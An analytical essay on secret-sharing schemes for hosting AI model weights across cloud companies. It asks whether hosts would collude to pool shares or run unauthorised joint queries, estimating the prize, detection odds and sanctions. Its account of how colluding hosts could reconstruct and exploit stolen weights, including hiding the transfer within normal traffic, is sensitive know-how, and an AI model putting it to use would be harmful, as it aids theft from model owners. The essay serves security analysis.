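# Would the hosts collude? A game-theoretic analysis of secret-shared AI model weights

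## How model weights are split among hosts, and how hosts could collude

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for dividing information among several parties so that no single party can read it. An AI developer could use it to run a model on other companies' computers without showing them the model. The developer (the owner) splits the model's weights into pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different company (a host), which stores it and does its part of the computation. Too few shares provably reveal nothing about the model, but hosts could collude by combining enough shares to reconstruct the weights. Whether profit-seeking companies would do so depends on what the weights are worth to them and what they risk by taking them.

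A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A language model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and turns the result back into text, so anyone who has the weights and knows the order of the operations has the model. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Large organisations now protect secret weights with private clouds, encrypted delivery or legal agreements, according to *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Encrypted delivery protects the weights only in transit, because ordinary computation needs them in readable form. Secret sharing would avoid exposing them during the computation.

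### Splitting a single weight

Suppose that one weight is the number 42, and that all arithmetic runs on a clock with 100 positions, so that 99 + 1 gives 0. The owner draws two random numbers, say 17 and 58, and chooses a third, 67, so that all three add up to 42 on the clock (17 + 58 + 67 = 142, which wraps around to 42). Each of three hosts receives one number. The hosts with 17 and 58 can add their numbers to get 75, but the missing number could be anything from 0 to 99, and each possibility gives a different weight. They therefore learn nothing about the weight, not even which values are more likely. This method is called additive sharing, and rebuilding the weight requires the numbers from all the hosts.

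Real weights are fractions, which the owner first converts to whole numbers. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a two-server system from the software company SAP, multiplies each value by 2^16 and rounds the result, and uses a clock with 2^64 positions.

Adi Shamir's 1979 method lets the owner choose how many hosts are needed to rebuild the weights. Suppose the weight is still 42, but the clock has 101 positions, since the method needs a prime number. The owner picks a random slope, say 30, and draws the line y = 42 + 30x, whose height at x = 0 is the weight. Host 1 receives the height at x = 1, which is 72. Host 2 receives the height at x = 2, which is 102, or 1 on the clock, and host 3 receives the height at x = 3, which is 132, or 31 on the clock. Two points determine a line, so hosts 1 and 2 can recover the weight by computing 2 × 72 − 1 = 143, or 42 on the clock, and any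 other pair can do a similar calculation. A host that knows only its own point can't rule out any weight, because a line runs from that point to every possible weight. For a higher threshold, the owner replaces the line with a curve of degree t − 1, which takes t points to determine. The result is a t-of-n scheme, in which any t of the n hosts can rebuild the weights.

Additive pieces can also give a threshold of two out of three. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the Ant Group system that first ran a language model with 7 billion weights on shares, gives each host two of the three pieces. With the numbers above, host A would hold 17 and 58, host B 58 and 67, and host C 67 and 17. Each host lacks one piece, which either of the other two can supply.

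### Computing on shares

Reassembling the weights to answer a prompt would defeat most of the purpose of splitting them, so the hosts use secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to one another. The user also splits the prompt into shares. The hosts compute on their shares of the weights and the prompt, and the user adds up the resulting shares to get the answer.

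Adding two secrets takes almost no work, because the hosts don't need to send each other any messages. Suppose the three hosts hold 42 as the shares 17, 58 and 67, and a second secret, 5, as 90, 11 and 4. Each host adds its own two shares on the 100-position clock. The results are 7, 69 and 71, which are shares of 47. Multiplying a secret by a number that everyone knows is just as easy.

Multiplying two secrets is harder because each secret is a sum of three pieces, so the product is a sum of nine small products. If each host held only one piece of each secret, some of these products would need pieces from two different hosts. In the scheme of Dong and colleagues, each host holds two pieces of each secret, so it can compute and add up its share of three of the nine products on its own. The three subtotals are an additive sharing of the answer. Each host then masks its subtotal with random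 numbers that cancel out in the total and sends the masked subtotal to a neighbour. Every host now holds two pieces of the answer, so the next multiplication can begin.

Where each host has only one piece, the hosts usually multiply two secret numbers x and y with a Beaver triple, which consists of two random secret numbers a and b and their product c. The hosts receive shares of the triple in advance. They first reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which disclose nothing about x or y because a and b are random and never reused. They then use d, e and their shares of the triple to compute shares of xy. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) gives the formula as xy = c + db + ea + de. With x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 4, the differences are 4 and 3, and the sum is 8 + 16 + 6 + 12 = 42.

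A language model also uses operations other than addition and multiplication, such as comparisons and exponentials. Hosts can compute these only through longer exchanges with each other or by approximation, and in most systems these operations take up most of the time.

### What it costs, and whom it usually protects

Most research on private inference (inference means running a trained model) aims to protect the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, and that company can read the weights. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems and counted 49 that protect both the input and the model. It uses "model privacy" to mean that the *client* cannot see the weights, whereas the arrangement considered here is meant to hide them from the hosts. *SpliTEE* (2026) is typical of the systems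 that hide weights only from the client, since the service provider runs the model on its own server. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a two-server system, the weights are public by default and only the prompt is secret.

Hiding the weights from every host takes more communication than hiding only the prompt. If the hosts know the weights, each can multiply its share of the prompt by them without sending a message. If the weights are secret, every such layer needs Beaver triples and communication (*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction*, 2026). Some of the most impressive recent speeds come from avoiding this work in ways that are not open to an owner whose whole model is secret. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, report a protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than the earlier leader,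 SIGMA, and can handle a model with 70 billion weights, but it serves models whose weights anyone may download. Capano and colleagues hide from both servers only the small part of the weights that the owner has trained on private data; about 99% of the parameters come from a public model and stay readable.

The *PUMA* design, in which the owner shares all the weights among three computing parties, is therefore the closest guide to how long generation would take. It took 164 seconds to generate one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-weight model, not counting the time to read the prompt. Das and colleagues project about 27 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion weights and about 2.6 hours for one with 405 billion. At that rate, a 500-token answer from the 70-billion-weight model would take more than nine days. Without cryptography, the same model needs tens of milliseconds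 per token.

These are extrapolations, and the larger model is 31 times the size of the largest one measured in the audit, so only the order of magnitude deserves much trust. They also assume a fast local network of 20 gigabits per second, and hosts that belong to different companies, in different buildings, may well have slower links.

Other designs are faster but have their own drawbacks. SIGMA, which relies on keys that a trusted dealer prepares beforehand, would need only about two minutes per token for a model with 70 billion weights, but each query would use up about 1.4 terabytes of keys. The dealer is also one more party that must not collude, since it knows the random numbers that disguise the hosts' data and could help a single host remove them.

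The largest model that any system in the audit has run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. This literature contains no evidence of a developer serving a frontier model from secret shares, which would be surprising given the overhead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead propose hardware enclaves, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Enclaves add less than 7% overhead in the benchmarks that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites, but the model's owner must trust the hardware.

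A frontier model could thus be hosted through secret sharing, though none currently is, but the incentive to collude is a more immediate problem. *TEE-BFT* (2025) raises it for enclaves at several cloud providers and for schemes that split a key among parties, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to when collusion becomes profitable.

### Two ways to collude

Collusion here means that t or more hosts use their shares together without the owner's authorisation. They can do this in two ways, which have rather different economics.

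One form of collusion is share pooling, in which the hosts combine their shares, rebuild the weights and keep a copy. Most cryptographers have this form in mind when they discuss collusion. For example, *MORSE* (2024), a two-server scheme for computing on secret data, equates collusion with the servers' revealing their shares to one another. The hosts need to pool their shares only once. Afterwards, each host that has a copy can run the model at ordinary speed, alter it or sell it, and the owner cannot take the copy back by ending the contract.

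The transfer would also be quick. At the eight bytes per weight that a 64-bit clock requires, one full set of pieces for a model with 70 billion weights is 560 gigabytes, which would take less than four minutes to send over the 20-gigabit link in the projections above. The hosts would send each other about 560 gigabytes anyway to generate 27 tokens, if the projected 21 gigabytes per token is right, so an owner who watched only the volume of traffic could easily miss the transfer.

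In the other form of collusion, the hosts keep their shares separate and jointly run queries that the owner has not authorised. They follow the normal protocol, except that one host supplies the prompt in place of a user. The computation on the shares does not check whether the prompt came from a paying customer. The closest parallel in the literature is in *Synopsis* (2025), which describes a system for finding trends in donated text messages. It notes that if all the servers worked together, they could change their code and regain access to the text of future messages.

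Hosts that query the model jointly get its answers but not a copy of its weights. The cryptography currently requires too much computation for them to use the model at scale, and each host needs the others for every new answer. If a host leaves or deletes its share and too few remain to meet the threshold, the others lose access. Hosts that distrust each other may still find joint queries attractive because no host can leave with the whole model.

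The group does not need to be larger than the one required for pooling. In the two-of-three scheme, host A can add its pieces 17 and 58 to get 75, and host B can contribute 67. These two numbers form an ordinary additive sharing of 42, so A and B can compute on it without C.

The two forms are not entirely separate, because someone who collects enough prompts and answers may be able to deduce a model's parameters or build an imitation. Secret sharing does not protect against such attacks, and Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use the model's outputs. Still, an imitation is slow to build and may be worse than the original, whereas pooling shares gives the exact weights at once.

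### The assumption that hosts do not collude

Security proofs for these protocols normally assume that fewer than t hosts are corrupt, which leaves open whether t hosts would collude. Dong and colleagues, with a threshold of two, assume that at most one of three parties is corrupt and that this party is "semi-honest", meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 rely on the semi-honest assumption.

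Papers that expect hosts not to collude usually give their reasons in a sentence or two. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) hides an owner's decision tree, a simple kind of model, from two cloud servers. It suggests using independent providers such as AWS and Azure, "making collusion unlikely in practice". *Pura* (2025), which presents a face-recognition scheme, argues that competing cloud providers have "no incentive to collude", because collusion would give a competitor evidence of it and could lose them business. *P²RAG* (2026) repeats a 2011 list by Microsoft researchers: collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' business interests.

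*MORSE* argues that each server will keep its share to itself, because handing it over would give the other server proof of a leak. The other server could then invoke privacy law against the first and capture its customers. This argument has some force against going first, but it weakens once both servers have handed something over, because each then holds evidence against the other and has as much to hide as the other does.

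Reputation is a less reliable deterrent than these passages suggest. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), which proposes contracts that discourage cloud providers from colluding, notes that the harm from exposure depends on things such as how loudly the client can complain and how good the provider's lawyers and publicists are. Some providers might avoid that harm by changing their identity.

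A larger gap in all of these arguments is that they describe what a host could lose by colluding without comparing it with what the host could gain. This may not matter when the secret is a hospital's decision tree, which is of little use to a large cloud company. It is more of a concern when the secret is a frontier model, which a cloud company could run, sell or learn from. Competition between hosts may then be a reason to collude as well as a reason not to, since a competitor in the AI market would want the weights.

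### Three hosts and three figures

Game theory puts a host's gain and loss from colluding on the same scale. It treats each host as a *rational party*, which does whatever maximises its own expected gain, instead of classing hosts as honest or corrupt. A rational host pools its share with others when it expects to gain more from pooling than from keeping the share secret. It differs from the semi-honest server of the security proofs, which follows the protocol whatever its incentives, and from a hacked host, which may do anything.

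In a simple case, the weights are split among three hosts, A, B and C, so that either any two can rebuild them (2-of-3) or all three are needed (3-of-3). With 2-of-3, the weights survive if one host goes out of business or loses its data, but a host that wants to collude has to persuade only one of the other two.

The case needs three more figures, which are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of what any real model or company is worth.

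| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W, the prize | total gain to the colluding hosts, before any penalty | $20 billion |
| F, the sanction | what one host loses if caught, apart from the owner's own future business | $50 billion |
| p, the detection probability | chance that someone discovers the collusion and attributes it to its members | 0.15 |

A host cannot know in advance whether it would get away with colluding, so it has to consider its *expected payoff*, which is the sum of the gain or loss in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a 15% chance of losing $50 billion counts as an expected loss of 0.15 × $50 billion = $7.5 billion. The method treats this gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of $7.5 billion, although a board of directors might fear the gamble more.

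A host's best choice also depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose A, B and C all keep their shares to themselves. If A alone then decides to use its share against the owner, it gains nothing, because one share reveals nothing. The same is true of B and C. Honest hosting is therefore a Nash equilibrium in both versions, however large the prize and even with no sanction.

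That is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition covers only changes that one party makes alone, and collusion involves hosts acting together. In the 2-of-3 version, two hosts that pool their shares may both gain, even though neither could gain anything alone.

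## What stolen model weights are worth to the hosts

Two hosts that pooled their shares could copy the model, and their gain would depend on what they could do with the copy. The example sets this prize, W, at $20 billion. Nobody publishes prices for stolen frontier models, so the only way to check the figure is to work through the possible uses of a copy: selling it, running it for customers, using it to improve a host's own models, and avoiding the cost of training. Nearly all of the prize comes from pooling shares, because joint queries are too slow for any of these uses.

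### Who could profit from a copy

Even a host with no AI business of its own could sell a copy. The most likely buyers are developers or governments that can run the model and are in countries where the owner can't easily sue. A buyer could test the model on hard questions before paying, but it would offer less because it has no way to check whether the seller will sell the same weights again.

Running the model for customers looks more lucrative, at least on an owner's own figures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's draft prospectus. Its computing bill for the same months was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that bill went to serving customers. On that estimate,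 serving cost less than about 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

A host with a stolen copy of Claude could not expect to earn as much from it as Anthropic does. It would have to offer the model as its own work, without the Claude name or the software, support and contracts that customers also pay for. The more customers it had, the more people could notice the resemblance to Claude. Using the copy only internally would be safer, but would be worth no more than the fees the host would otherwise have paid for a similar model.

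Hosts have plenty of processors, but any processor running a stolen model could be rented to a legitimate customer instead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. A host therefore has to subtract the lost rent from what it gains by running the model.

Several of the largest hosts also build their own models. Parekh's list of Anthropic's computing commitments includes $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's AWS, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to Nscale and Lambda, which mainly rent out computing power. Google develops the Gemini models, and Amazon released a model called Ergo in December 2026. Anthropic also rents capacity from xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. These companies don't hold Anthropic's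 weights in secret-shared form, but an owner that wanted to split a frontier model among hosts would have to choose from much the same companies.

A host of this kind could use the copy to improve its own models. It could start training from the stolen weights instead of from random numbers, have the stolen model write and grade practice problems for its own, or study the design for ideas. The weights don't contain the training data or methods, so the host wouldn't get all of the owner's knowledge. The gain would also be larger the further behind the host is. A host that is six months behind could catch up, while one that already has the best model would learn little from the second best. Some of these companies own stakes in the developers they host, which would offset part of the gain.

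Stealing the weights saves a host the cost of training only if it would otherwise have trained a comparable model. That saving is already part of the benefit to its own laboratory, so adding it would count it twice. Companies such as Nscale and Lambda would save nothing if they never meant to train a frontier model.

### Why the owner's market value and training bill mislead

The most anyone could say the weights are worth is the market value of the company that made them. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report. A few hours earlier it had been worth $2.01 trillion. The weights did not change in those hours, so about a quarter of a trillion dollars of the company's value must have depended on something else.

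Much of that value comes from things a thief could not take. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering. The company also has staff, customers and a brand. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure. These commitments are costs, but they also secure capacity that competitors want.

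Investors are mostly paying for models that don't exist yet. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to develop better AI faster. Hosts who steal a set of weights get one model, while the owner goes on to make the next. The owner also keeps its own copy of the stolen model, so the hosts' gain need not equal the owner's loss.

The training bill is much smaller, though it seems like a firmer figure. If all the computing that Anthropic did not use to serve customers in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, that part of its computing bill was about $6 billion, or $1 billion a month. The money paid for failed experiments and for work on several models, so the final training run of any one model probably cost much less. Spending has since risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a group that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending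 on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023.

Even an exact training cost would not measure what a copy is worth. A thief would pay no more than the cost of getting an equally useful model some other way, and that cost falls quickly after a model's release. But a model that brings in $16 billion in half a year may be worth more than it cost to make. The training cost is most useful as a rough upper limit on a copy's value to a host that is a rival developer and would otherwise have done the same work itself.

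### How quickly a copy loses value

A stolen model loses value as other models overtake it. Two measurements give an idea of how quickly this happens, one based on the price of AI and the other on the progress of models that anyone may download.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way, at different dates, to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop.

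This lowers the price a host can charge for answers from a stolen copy. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and better software, which would help the host too. Another part comes from newer models that need less computation for the same result, and the host can't get that benefit from old weights. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that new frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The owner's next release could therefore undercut the stolen copy.

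Suppose a host can sell $1 worth of answers at a computing cost of 18 cents, which is roughly Anthropic's ratio. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall by an average of 47% a quarter, which would reduce that $1 to 53 cents after three months and 28 cents after six. After about eight months, the price would reach 18 cents and the host would have no margin. Prices fall faster for a new level of performance, by about 66% a quarter at first, and at that rate the margin would last about five months. Cheaper chips would lengthen both periods somewhat.

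The example also shows why a 13-fold fall in price does not mean a 13-fold fall in the value of the weights. To a seller of answers, the weights are worth the total margin on all future answers. That total can vanish while the price per answer is still well above zero, or fall less than the price if lower prices bring in many more customers. The rate at which prices fall is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that tests are an imperfect guide to what people pay in practice, and earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

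The second measurement is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one, few buyers have a reason to pay a thief. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score and the release of each major open model with the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

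The most recent leader is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It came out on November 4, 2026, which was 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first reached Kimi's score. Hosts that stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have had about two months before a free model matched it on this index, or about three weeks if they had stolen it six weeks later. Anthropic had replaced the previous model, Fable 5, after only 84 days, by the dates Raschka uses.

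Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's own index shows an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Two to six months is a fair range for most commercial uses, but there is a real chance that the lag is longer.

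The lag in days does not directly measure a stolen model's dollar value, however. A stolen model may be worth a great deal until a free one catches up, since many users still pay for the most capable model even as open ones improve, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. After that, it may keep some value for buyers with special needs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open models are six to seven months behind in hacking ability, so a government or criminal group that wanted that ability might pay for a copy that an ordinary company would no longer want.

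Both measurements suggest that the hosts would collect most of the prize within half a year of the theft. Discounting future income therefore hardly changes W, though it greatly affects the value of an honest hosting contract. The measurements also cover only one version of the model. Hosts that receive shares of every new version could pool them again and gain a new prize each time.

### Cheaper substitutes and the cost of running a copy

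Instead of stealing the weights, a host could buy access to the model and train an imitation on its answers, which is called distillation. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, or 0.05% of a $1 billion monthly research bill. Training the imitation would cost extra, and developers' terms of service commonly forbid distillation, but a host could do it without trusting any other host.

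Distillation makes stolen weights worth less to a host, because the host should count only what they would give it beyond an imitation. That difference is still considerable. Someone who has the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, not just the token it picks. The owner can't close the account, limit the number of prompts or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. The original also has abilities that an imitation may lack because its maker never prompted for them. But for a rival developer that already has a strong model, a good set of answers may supply much of what it lacks.

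Computing power limits who can exploit a stolen copy on a large scale, but not who can use one. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes of memory. Eleven processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and a few more would provide working space. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, so a buyer could get one copy running for about a million dollars or less.

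Serving the public takes far more computing. Anthropic's ratio implies that a host would need about $150 million worth to earn 5% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year. A cloud company could easily find that much, but few outside buyers could, and those with the most computing power tend to have frontier models already. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

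### Low, middle and high estimates of W

The estimates below assume that the owner has split a current frontier model and that the hosts pool their shares soon after its release. The figures for Anthropic's revenue and computing costs come from the sources above. The market shares, the buyer's budget and the fraction of research saved are guesses.

| Estimate | Who colludes and how they profit | Assumptions | W |
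|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Two hosts without models of their own sell one copy to a small developer | The copy saves the buyer three months of research at $200 million a month, and the buyer pays half of the saving | $0.3 billion |
| Middle | One of the hosts is a rival developer three months behind; it uses the copy in its research and serves it under its own name | The copy saves half of three months' research at $1 billion a month ($1.5 billion); serving brings in 5% of Anthropic's revenue for a quarter, then a second quarter at prices 66% lower ($0.8 billion) | $2.3 billion |
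| High | Both hosts are rival developers six months behind; both use and serve the copy | Each saves six months' research at $2.2 billion a month ($27 billion in all); together they take 20% of Anthropic's revenue for a quarter, then a second quarter at prices 47% lower ($4 billion) | $31 billion |

The serving figures start from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz reports. The middle case takes 5% of that, or $840 million, and subtracts about $150 million for computing, which leaves $690 million. In the host's second quarter of serving, the same answers bring in only $286 million and computing still costs $150 million, so the host earns about $135 million more and then has little reason to continue. The monthly research cost in the high case assumes that two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to research, as in the first half of the year. The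 high case also leaves out competition between two rivals with the same model, which would reduce the gain to each.

The example's $20 billion is nearly nine times the middle estimate and about two-thirds of the high one. It is a plausible prize if both colluding hosts are large AI developers well behind the owner, but much too large if they only rent out processors. Research savings make up most of the high estimate, so the choice of hosts affects W more than any assumption about prices or customers. An owner can't reduce the prize to the low estimate just by avoiding rivals, because a host without models could sell its copy to a rival, possibly for billions of dollars.

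All three estimates could be too low if the stolen model is good enough to speed up AI research. A rival would then skip months of work and also do its later work faster, and it might take customers and investment from the owner for years. If the theft moved 5% of Anthropic's first-day market value to the hosts, W would be about $88 billion. That figure is speculative, but it is a good reason for an owner to plan for $20 billion without treating it as the worst case.

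## What a cloud provider loses if collusion comes to light

The example sets the sanction, F, at $50 billion for each colluding host. No public case exists of a cloud company pooling the shares of a model, so any estimate has to start from other kinds of corporate trouble. One approach is to measure how far a company's stock price falls after a security breach. The other is to add up the separate costs, such as departing customers, damages and repairs. Both approaches estimate the same loss, so each can be used to check the other, but adding them together would count the loss twice.

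### What a fall in share price measures

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to make. When the price drops on bad news, the fall in the company's total market value is roughly investors' estimate of the profits it will lose. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, so economists use an event study to isolate the effect of the news. They compare the share's actual return (its percentage change in price) with the return they would have expected from the market's movement, and call the difference the abnormal return.

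Suppose a host's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. In the three days around the news of a breach, the market rises by 1%, so the shares should rise by 1.2%. They rise by only 0.2%, so the abnormal return is −1%. If the company is worth $1.8 trillion, the news has cost its shareholders $18 billion, even though the share price rose.

One company's abnormal return is weak evidence, because something else may have happened in the same week. Researchers therefore average the returns over many incidents.

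The fall in a company's share price already includes the fines and lost customers that investors expect. If they expect the company to pay $5 billion in fines and lose $10 billion in profits from departing customers, its market value should fall by about $15 billion. Adding the $5 billion to that fall would count the fines twice.

*TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) estimates F for a large cloud provider at $135 billion by applying 7.5%, its figure for the average fall in company value after a breach, to a company worth $1.8 trillion. The paper also discusses legal penalties, lost customers and remediation, but doesn't add them to this estimate, which is 2.7 times the sanction in the example.

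### How far shares fall after a breach

The 7.5% comes from a 2023 article in *Harvard Business Review*, and event studies generally find much smaller falls. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Over the three days centred on the news, the average abnormal return was between −0.74% and −0.89%, depending on the method. The average fall was larger for data breaches, at about 1.3%.

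Maréchal and colleagues review earlier studies with similar results. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.77% after cyberattacks, and Johnson, Kang and Lawson (2017) found a fall of 0.37% after data breaches. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found a larger fall of 3.5%, but they measured it over a full year, when many other things can affect a share price.

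| Basis for the estimate | Fall | Loss to a company worth $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, data breaches | 0.37% | $7 billion |
| Kamiya and colleagues, cyberattacks | 0.77% | $14 billion |
| Round figure for an ordinary breach | 1% | $18 billion |
| Maréchal and colleagues, data breaches | 1.3% | $23 billion |
| Lending and colleagues, over one year | 3.5% | $63 billion |
| Shamis and colleagues | 7.5% | $135 billion |

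Even the smaller figures are uncertain. Breaches tend to hit similar companies and can unsettle the whole market, so 167 incidents carry less information than 167 unrelated ones would. When Maréchal and colleagues corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the average fall across all incidents from zero. But a meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 breach announcements, found a statistically significant fall. The effect is probably real, but nothing in this literature supports an average fall of 7.5% for large companies.

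The dollar amounts in these studies are also small for a large cloud provider. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) reports average losses of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days, across 776 incidents at US companies. The $18 billion loss from a 1% fall is about 29 times the three-day average. Most companies in such samples are much smaller than Amazon or Google, and it isn't clear that companies that large lose the same percentage. Maréchal and colleagues found weak evidence that larger companies' shares fall by a smaller percentage.

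The measured loss also depends on which days are counted. Michel, Oded and Shaked, in *Do security breaches matter?*, found that between 2005 and 2017 share prices tended to fall before a breach appeared in the media, presumably because the news had leaked, and to rise afterwards, often by more than they had lost. If that pattern is general, a three-day fall overstates the lasting damage in some cases and misses the early part of it in others.

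### Breaches at cloud and identity companies

Some companies' share prices have fallen much more than the averages. Okta, which handles employees' logins for other companies, fell about 12% on news of a breach, according to Shamis and colleagues. In October 2023 it disclosed that hackers had entered its customer-support system. Its revenue still grew by 15% in its next full financial year.

Microsoft had a more serious intrusion that summer, when Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials. A US government review board later called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft's market value still passed $3 trillion in January 2024, and its cloud business kept growing by roughly 30% a year. In 2024, hackers used stolen passwords to copy data from the accounts of many customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data. Snowflake's revenue grew by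 29% in that financial year.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the breaches, because demand for cloud computing was rising quickly and the companies might have grown faster without them. Still, they suggest that few customers left. Okta and Microsoft may also have fared differently because of what they sell. Secure logins are nearly all of Okta's business, while Microsoft has many products that a stolen email key doesn't affect. The largest hosts resemble Microsoft in this respect.

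### How theft differs from an accident

In all of these cases the company was a victim of hackers, or at worst careless, whereas hosts that pooled their shares of the weights would be stealing from their own customer. Shamis and colleagues expect deliberate collusion to harm a provider's reputation more than the breaches behind their 7.5% figure did.

Improving security can reassure customers who doubt a provider's competence after a breach, but not those who doubt its honesty after it commits a theft. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that a company's shares fall further after an attack when the attack is severe, when it is the company's first, when influential media report it, and when customers expect the company to protect their privacy. The theft of a frontier model by two large cloud companies would probably meet all four conditions.

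Volkswagen's losses are a better guide to the upper end of the range. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that the carmaker had rigged its diesel engines to pass emissions tests. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two days, and the affair has since cost it more than €30 billion. The same fall in share price would take about $600 billion off the value of a cloud provider worth $1.8 trillion.

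A colluding host would probably lose a smaller proportion than that. Volkswagen deceived millions of buyers, many of whom could claim compensation. A host that stole one developer's weights would wrong one very large customer, and a retailer or hospital that used the same cloud might lose nothing.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

The evidence on how customers react to a breach is mixed. In *Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, Ferrari found that customers reacted less negatively than the stock market did. But Lending and colleagues found that banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost a considerable amount of sales.

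Cloud customers have particular reasons to stay. Leaving would mean moving their data and rewriting software that relies on the provider's own services, and many have signed long contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion in signed contracts at the end of September 2026. A provider's wrongdoing against somebody else usually doesn't entitle a customer to cancel such a contract. If two of the three largest cloud companies had colluded, customers would also have few alternatives.

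Suppose a cloud business has revenue of $100 billion a year and keeps 35% of it as profit. If the scandal drove away a tenth of its business for three years, it would lose $10.5 billion in profit. If it lost a quarter for five years, the loss would be about $44 billion. Both the share of business lost and the duration are guesses. Other AI developers would probably leave first, because their models would be at the same risk, followed by banks and government agencies with secrets of their own.

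### Damages, fines and repairs

Trade-secret law is the most obvious basis for a case against the hosts. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue a company that obtains or uses a secret by improper means, which include breaking a duty to keep it confidential. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, and splitting it into shares would be good evidence of that. A court can award the owner's losses plus any further gain the thief made. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top.

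The Economic Espionage Act also allows a criminal fine of up to three times the secret's value to the company that stole it, including the research costs it avoided. If two hosts split the example's $20 billion prize equally, each gains $10 billion and could owe up to $30 billion in damages and another $30 billion in fines. The example treats F as fixed, but these limits rise with the prize, so a court could in principle punish a more valuable theft more heavily.

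In practice, awards have been much smaller. A Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian $2.04 billion against its competitor Pegasystems in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later. In 2024 a California jury awarded Propel Fuels $605 million against the oil refiner Phillips 66, and the judge added $195 million in 2025.

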